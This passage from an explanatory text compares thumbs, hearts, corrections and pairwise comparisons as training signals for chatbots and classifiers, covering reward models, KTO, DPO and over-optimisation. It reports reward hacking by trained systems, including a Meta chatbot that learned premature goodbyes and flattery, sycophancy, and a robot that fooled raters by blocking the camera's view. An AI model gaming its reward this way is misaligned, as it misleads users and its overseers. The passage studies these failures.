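OpenAI's accounts don't say how much weight the thumbs had. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published the weights for a similar experiment at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used its score to train a chat model, alongside a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They compared three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts from real users:

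| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements. As the weight on hearts rose, the replies became more cheerful and less helpful.

Replies from the versions trained for hearts also contained more goodbyes. People often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished. In one conversation, it answered one unintelligible message after another with a farewell. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original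 model.

Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Every 100,000 replies also contained about 2,080 more goodbyes, or 74 for each extra heart.

### Why predicted thumbs made a poor target

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models to play characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between replies. The researchers also trained models to predict whether a user would, for example, give a reply a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

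In a small study, predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up and whether they would continue the conversation closely matched the preference model's ranking of chat model versions. Nie and colleagues still concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. A score can rank finished models correctly on average and still contain errors that a model will exploit when trained to raise the score. Nie and colleagues found four sources of such errors.

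Users often give a thumbs up to the concrete answer that follows a clarifying question, but not to the question itself. The predictor therefore scores a long answer above a question, even when the model has to ask the question to answer correctly. A support chatbot trained this way might guess whether "sort out my bill" means a refund or an explanation instead of asking the customer.

Thumbs up also tend to come at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The predictor learns to associate approval with flattery and farewells. Nie and colleagues connect this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, and it also fits the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment.

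The share of thumbs up differs between types of request, too. Suppose romantic role play gets 90% thumbs up, requests for images get 60%, and each type receives half of the ratings. A predictor that recognised only the type of request would score a random approved reply above a random rejected one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. It would appear to have learned something about quality, but it would give every reply to the same request the same score, so it couldn't help the chat model choose a better one.

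Earlier turns cause a similar problem. If a user has just written "You're wonderful", a thumbs up is likely whatever the model writes next. Nie and colleagues found that their predictors relied too much on these signs of satisfaction and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

The researchers had also seen that training too hard on any reward model can make a chat model less engaging. According to a reward model for conversations with real users, the twelfth version of their chat model won 70.7% of comparisons with the version before it. Successful versions had usually won between 50% and 65%. A reward model for internal test conversations put the twelfth version's win rate at only 43.7%. When Meta tested this version on users, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the chat model had learned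 to score well on the reward model in ways that didn't carry over to real conversations. They don't attribute this failure to thumbs in particular.

### How Meta used the predictions instead

Meta still uses the predictions of a thumbs up and of a continued conversation, but in a more limited way, to help rank candidate replies. For each prompt, a model writes several candidates, reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The predictions can only favour a reply that a model has already written, which limits how much their errors can change the chat model in one round.

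Repeated rounds can still add up. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies, and their model learned to say goodbye too often. Suppose that 1% of replies contain a goodbye and that the scoring always prefers such a reply. At least one of four replies then contains a goodbye with probability

1 − 0.99^4 = 0.039, or about 4%.

If the model learns to say goodbye that often and the process repeats, the share rises to 15% after the second round and 47% after the third. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps, but they also used other rewards that opposed the habit. Nie and colleagues rebuild their examples once for each new version of the chat model and test each version on users before continuing, so they have a chance to notice a new habit before it grows.

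Some bad habits have causes other than the reward. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so using emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier turns. This result supports OpenAI's caution about blaming one change.

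### Who clicks

Users give a thumbs up or down in only a small share of conversations. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, a programming assistant. Its 372 users took about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 of the 6,300 conversations, or 2%.

Users decide when to click, and those who do may differ from the rest. If the clicks were a random sample, a low rate of clicking wouldn't matter much, because even 200 ratings would measure the approval rate to within about seven percentage points.

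*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users leave feedback more often, and proposes a correction based on topics. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations. In 8,000 of them, people ask about programming, 90% of the answers are good, and users rate 0.5% of the conversations. In the other 2,000, people ask about bills, 60% of the answers are good, and users rate 2%. Each topic then gets 40 ratings. If the ratings are accurate, 36 are thumbs up for programming and 24 for bills, which gives an approval rate of 60 ÷ 80 = 75%. Weighting each topic by its true share of conversations gives the right figure:

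0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%

The correction works only if, within a topic, people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers. If dissatisfied programmers clicked four times as often as satisfied ones, the measured approval rate for programming would be 69% instead of 90%, and reweighting the topics wouldn't correct the error.

Screen design also affects who clicks. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on those features. These products almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some did so only on their websites, not in their mobile versions. Two products with equally good answers could therefore have different approval rates.

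The researchers also tested a feedback form with 13 eBay users. They disagreed about whether a thumb rated the text they had just received or the whole feature. When the researchers asked them to imagine a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it, because they thought the thumbs were just a vote. Some of the worst answers may never get a thumbs down. A test this small can't show how common this is, but it supports the researchers' advice to offer a separate "Report a problem" option and let people give a reason for their thumb rating.

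### Approval of harmful conversations

Even if everyone clicked, a thumbs up wouldn't always mean that an answer was good for the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand moral judgements and personal decisions to the model. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

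Among conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still had an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was much lower when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written for them, and these users often expressed regret. Unlike someone who regrets a message, a user who has come to believe a false story doesn't know that something went wrong.

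The comparison has limits. The ratings covered whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer. The model that sorted the conversations also sometimes made mistakes. Still, if many users had noticed and disliked the risky answers, the share of thumbs up should have been lower.

People may also rate generously. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to interview users about their experience and score their answers. The users' own ratings were much more lenient than these scores and only weakly related to them.

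### What users know

There is still a good case for collecting thumbs ratings. OpenAI calls the signal often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The person who clicks may know that the code didn't run or that the answer missed the point of the question, which an outside rater who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell.

Experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues support this, since models corrected more mistakes with users' comments than without them. The researchers suspect that the comments contain information missing from the model's weights. They expect feedback to help in training as well, but they tested it only on revisions. A thumbs up or down also carries less information than a written comment.

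Clicks can also predict what users will do. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of which Meta had directly trained to earn hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the measured changes in the rate of hearts. The researchers also followed new users into their second week. The odds that a user stayed were 5% higher when the share of thumbs up on the first day was ten percentage points higher, and 7% lower when the share of thumbs down was ten points higher. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who likes chatbots may be more likely both to click and to return.

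Hearts are less useful as a measure of quality once a model trains on them. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally correlated with helpfulness, but when they trained the chatbot for hearts, it received more of them and became less helpful. A company can avoid this by keeping some of its feedback out of training and using that feedback to find problems. OpenAI monitored user feedback and other signals during the weekend after it released the GPT-4o update, then decided to withdraw it.

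### Labels that people don't want

A classifier's labels are easier to check than a chatbot's replies. If a company's rule is to label every request for money back "refund", an employee can compare the ticket with the rule. But someone affected by a label, such as a customer whose insurance claim the company has refused or a person whose post a website has removed, may reject it even when it is right. Han and colleagues found the same problem in their reward model. It gave low scores to some justified refusals because users seldom like being refused, and filtering the training data for safety barely helped.

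Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts, 950 of them correctly, and asks each post's author whether the removal was right. The authors click "no" on 80% of the correct removals and 96% of the wrong ones. That gives 760 + 48 = 808 "no" clicks, of which only 48 are on wrong removals. A "no" click therefore raises the chance that a removal was wrong from 5% to just 5.9%.

Using these clicks as a reward would make the classifier worse, because it would get the most approval by removing nothing. Authors would approve only a fifth of the correct removals but would probably approve nearly every decision to leave their posts up.

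Customers probably care less whether the company files their ticket under "billing" or "refund", but their ratings could still bias a classifier trained on them. A customer who gets money back may give the whole exchange a thumbs up, and one who learns that a charge was correct may give it a thumbs down, even if both tickets went to the right department. If "refund" tickets get more thumbs up for this reason, the classifier could start sending billing questions to the refund team. An employee who checks labels has less reason to prefer one outcome, so their click is better evidence, although seeing the proposed label first can still influence it.

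The website can treat an author's rejection as an appeal instead. A reviewer with no stake in the outcome compares the post with the written rule, and only the reviewer's label goes into the training data. In the example, the reviewer would read 808 posts to find 48 mistakes and would miss the two wrong removals that the authors accepted.

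## Reward models trained on human preferences, compared with clicks

A thumbs up rates one reply by itself, so it partly reflects how generous the user is. Someone comparing two outputs only has to say which is better. Researchers often fit a reward model to such comparisons and then use its scores to train another model.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot called Hopper.

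Hopper began by moving at random. Three processes then ran side by side:

1. Hopper moved around in the simulation, and a policy gradient made movements more likely if the reward model gave them high scores.
2. The software picked two clips of Hopper, each about a second and a half long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie or said that they couldn't compare the two.
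3. The software fitted the reward model, a small neural network, to the answers so far.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, although they hired contractors for most of their other tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) counts the feedback as about 900 bits, the maximum for 900 choices between two clips. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

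### What one comparison does to the scores

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are r(A) and r(B), the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, predicts the person's choice:

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted probability that a clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two totals, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss for one comparison is −ln P(the preferred clip), the same cross-entropy loss as in the ticket example, with two clips in place of the labels.

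Suppose Hopper tips backwards in clip A, which gets a total of 0.5, and hops forwards in clip B, which gets 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.5) = 0.38. The person picks A, so the loss is −ln(0.38) = 0.97. The slope of the loss is −0.62 with respect to A's total and +0.62 with respect to B's. If the software could change the totals directly, one step with a learning rate of 1 would raise A's total to 1.12 and lower B's to 0.38, and the predicted probability that the person prefers A would rise to 0.68.

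In practice, the software changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar movements change too, just as correcting one ticket affected similar tickets.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 0.05, so the loss never exceeds −ln(0.05) = 3.0. Without this limit, a careless answer about two clips with very different scores could cause a much larger loss.

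### Why so few answers were enough

Hopper, a simulated robot, accumulated about 70 hours of experience. People made 900 comparisons between short clips of it, which add up to 45 minutes, or about 1% of the total. The reward model scored the rest. Cursor's Tab model, by contrast, gets its rewards directly from users, so every scored suggestion needs a user's response.

The reward model also had fairly little to learn. OpenAI's handwritten formula for the backflip uses six numbers describing the robot's position and movement and three describing its motor commands. Two moments with similar numbers should probably get similar scores, so an answer about one is a good guide to the other. By contrast, two tickets can be about the same month's charge and still need different labels.

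Asking questions throughout training was also important. As Hopper improved, the clips showed its latest attempts, so people judged the behaviour that the reward model now had to score. In other tasks, the researchers tried collecting all the answers at the start, using software that answered according to the task's true reward, but this worked badly. In the video game Pong, the game-playing model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early answers.

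The researchers also tried to pick the most useful questions by training several reward models and asking about the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Mistakes by real people made their answers moderately less useful. On Atari games, 5,500 human answers often helped about as much as 3,300 perfect ones. On the robotics tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as perfect ones, except on one task where they were more useful.

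### From robots to language models

OpenAI later used the method to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements:

| Stage | Prompts | What people did | What the software trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 13,000 | Wrote good answers | GPT-3, to imitate the answers |
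| Comparisons | 33,000 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt | A reward model with 6 billion weights |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing | The model from the demonstration stage, using the reward model's scores |

Ranking nine answers produces 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs, but they are far from independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. The whole ranking carries at most log2(9!) = 18.5 bits. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together.

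People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose answers they had trained on, and 69.6% of other contractors' choices. A reward model therefore predicted a new contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would.

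However, agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, unlike labels in a mathematical dataset, preference data are not ground truth. Reasonable people may disagree, and they may prefer an answer because it is longer or sounds more confident. A company can settle a dispute over a ticket by checking its filing rules, but there is often no rule for choosing between two well-written answers.

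### Training on single approvals and rejections

Most products show users one output at a time, so they collect approvals and rejections instead of comparisons between pairs of outputs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a way to train a language model directly on this feedback, without a reward model. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also needs no separate reward model but trains on pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

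KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each answer, the software calculates

r = ln(probability now ÷ probability before training).

It also estimates a reference point, z, for how much training has raised the probability of answers in general. The value of the answer is then

σ(β × (r − z)) if the user approved it, and σ(β × (z − r)) if the user rejected it,

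where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−u) and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training tries to increase these values. The reference point prevents the model from succeeding by making every answer it sees more likely, a problem that Lawrence and Riezler had to solve for their semantic parser.

An answer has the most influence on training when r is close to z and hardly any when r is far from it. If training has already made an approved answer much less likely, the approval has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against false feedback, but they acknowledge that it can also prevent the model from learning from difficult examples it needs. A surprising click on a ticket could be false feedback or one of those difficult examples.

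KTO performed better than the researchers had expected. Trained on the same data, a model scored 53.5% on a mathematics test with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. In another experiment, KTO matched DPO even after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the approved answers and gave the remaining ones more weight.

They recommend choosing the weights so that approvals in total count 1 to 1.5 times as much as rejections. If employees approve 950 tickets and reject 50, each rejection would need 13 to 19 times the weight of an approval. This makes sense if the rejections are accurate. But annotators as strict as those in Tsymbalov's support chat would wrongly reject many of a good classifier's labels, and the extra weight would increase the effect of those mistakes.

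Newer experiments have found smaller differences between binary and paired feedback. The closest comparison is in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which trained the same model with KTO (binary) and DPO (paired) on programs from the same pool. Software had marked each program as passing or failing. KTO did better on five of seven measures of how often the trained model's code passed tests, but the two methods were never more than 1.2 percentage points apart.

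*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares training methods on models of several sizes. The main methods that keep a copy of the original model for reference, such as DPO and KTO, scored within 0.7 points of each other on models with half a billion weights and within 1.2 points on models with 1.5 billion. The paper estimates that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point, and model size by about 50.

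These results make it hard to argue that a company needs pairs. However, the marks in the programming experiment came from automatic tests, which apply the same standard every time, and people may not. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave much more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring them, but comparisons aren't always better training data. When software supplied both the comparisons and the exact scores, comparisons worked much better for the robots, but neither was consistently better for Atari games. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also finds that neither is consistently better across other studies.

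A comparison also takes more work, because someone has to judge two outputs. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) used simulated feedback to adapt a translation system to news commentary. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. Scores for single translations raised the system's BLEU from 0.258 to 0.271, and comparisons between two translations raised it to 0.273. A system trained on human translations of news commentary reached 0.285. Comparisons did slightly better than single scores, but Sokolov and colleagues count them as twice as much work.

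### Ten labels and one right answer

When an employee corrects the label on the double-charge ticket to "refund", the correction implies that "refund" is better than each of the nine other labels, so it provides nine preferences at once. Confirming a proposed label that is right also provides nine.

Suppose the company instead showed employees two labels at a time and made them choose one. Each answer would rule out one label, so finding the correct label would take nine comparisons. If employees could also answer "neither", it would take at most five.

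A rejection of "billing" implies only that one of the nine other labels is better. If software recorded it as nine preferences over "billing", eight would be false. For a refund request, for example, "delivery" is no better than "billing", since both are wrong.

The Bradley–Terry formula, when extended to all ten labels, becomes the softmax formula the classifier already uses. A reward model trained on the corrections would be a second classifier trained on the same data. Training the original classifier with its scores would add no new evidence about the right labels, but could pass on the reward model's mistakes.

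KTO also changes little here. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a classifier with two classes, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for learning from yes-or-no labels. The variant gives less weight to examples the classifier is already confident about and can weight approvals and rejections differently.

A reward model is unnecessary when the list of labels is short, each ticket has one right label and employees can name it. It becomes useful when people can't list the possible outputs. If the support department also wants a model to write replies to customers, an employee can't pick the right reply from a menu, and writing one takes time. Choosing the better of two drafts is quicker, and a reward model trained on these choices can score thousands of drafts that no employee has read.

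Comparisons also help when quality is a matter of degree. Two replies may both explain the refund correctly, but one may be clearer, and a yes-or-no answer can't record that difference. Comparisons can help with labels too, if some mistakes are worse than others. For the ticket about the crashed app and the two charges, the company might want to know that "billing" is best, "technical fault" is acceptable and "delivery" is useless. With only ten labels, though, an employee could rank the best few directly.

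People can also compare outputs without an agreed definition of a good one. The researchers could recognise a backflip more easily than write a formula for it, and most people would find "helpful" even harder to define. Classification made up only 3.5% of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' comparison data, and open-ended writing was by far the largest category.

### How training exploits the reward model's errors

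Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible replies sensibly, except for one terrible reply that it rates highest. If the software picks the highest-scoring of four random replies, it picks the terrible one 0.4% of the time. If it picks from all 1,000, it does so every time. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, so more training makes such errors more likely to affect the replies. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The goodbyes in Meta's chatbot are an example.

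Ouyang and colleagues limited the problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

penalty = β × ln(probability now ÷ probability before reinforcement learning)

If β is 0.1, an answer that training has made 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln(20) = 0.30 points. A small error in the reward model therefore can't outweigh the penalty for a large change in the model's behaviour.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance changes as training continues. Measuring this with people would have taken too many judgements, so a "gold" reward model supplied the preferences instead. The researchers fitted other reward models to those preferences, optimised outputs against them and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

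gain = d × (a − b × ln(d)).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved since training began. The values of a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it trained on. With invented values of a = 2 and b = 1, the gain is 2.0 at d = 1, peaks at 2.7 when d = 2.7, and falls back to 2.0 at d = 5. It reaches zero at d = 7.4, beyond which the model would be worse than before training.

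Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. These methods still learn from a limited number of comparisons, and continued training can exploit whatever those comparisons don't determine.

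More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best gain a model can achieve. It grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln(M) and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Increasing K beyond about ln(M) brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling this limit means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000.

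The tests of the rule used a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gains followed the predicted curve closely, although a curve based on ln(M) without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The pattern persisted when noise changed a third of the preferences. As in the 2022 experiments, no people took part, so the rule still needs testing with human answers.

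The rule gives a rough idea of how much one more comparison helps. If K is large enough, adding one comparison to M existing ones raises √ln(M) by a fraction of about 1 ÷ (2 × M × ln(M)). That is one part in 12,000 after 900 comparisons and one part in 690,000 after 33,000. These are averages, and a comparison that exposes a serious error could help much more.

### Whether one later comparison can repair a reward model

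Suppose a reward model scores a flattering reply 6 points above a frank one, and a person then prefers the frank reply. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the slope for each score is almost 1, the largest it can be. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would reduce the slope here to 0.04, because such a surprising answer is then probably a mistake. This assumption limits the damage from a careless answer, but it also makes a true correction about 23 times weaker.

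Aouad and colleagues used 600 comparisons for each update and a learning rate of 0.00001, so a correction entered as one new comparison would be a six-hundredth of the data for one very small update. Repeating it many times would have more effect, but would also change the scores of other replies. The reward model might learn to prefer frank business advice, or it might give lower scores to all friendly replies.

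Repairing a reward model doesn't change a chatbot already trained on its old scores. The developers have to run more reinforcement learning, which may expose another error. Christiano and colleagues handled this by continuing to collect comparisons while the model trained. For Atari games, they fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers still affected it as the total grew. A steady supply of new answers can therefore keep a reward model accurate, even though one answer has little effect.

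Developers can also use a better judge for difficult cases. The method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends pairs to a stronger language model when the reward model is unsure, and uses the answers immediately in training. It doesn't retrain the reward model on those answers, though the paper mentions this as a natural extension. The method would miss the flattering reply if the reward model was confident in its wrong score.

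Sometimes people give the wrong feedback. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera. It looked as if it was holding the object, so the people watching approved. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. They first had to understand what had gone wrong, as Cursor did before it changed Composer's reward.

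### Clicks and comparisons side by side

The table applies to feedback that the software uses for training. The comparison here is between two draft replies to a customer.

| | Confirmation | Rejection | Correction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person answers | Is "billing" right? Yes. | Is "billing" right? No. | Which label is right? | Which draft is better? |
| What a true answer establishes | The proposed label is right, so it beats the nine others | One of the nine other labels is right | The named label is right, so it beats the nine others | One draft is better than the other, though both may be bad |
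| How it spreads | Similar tickets move towards the proposed label, but only slightly if the classifier was already confident | Similar tickets move away from the rejected label, mostly towards the classifier's next choice | Similar tickets move towards the named label, even if some belong elsewhere | The reward model's scores for similar drafts change, and further training passes the change on to the model that writes them |
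| How it fails | The employee approves a wrong label after seeing it proposed | The classifier's next choice is also wrong, or the employee rejected a right label | The employee names the wrong label, or the change affects tickets that were already right | People prefer the wrong draft, or training exploits errors in the reward model's scores |
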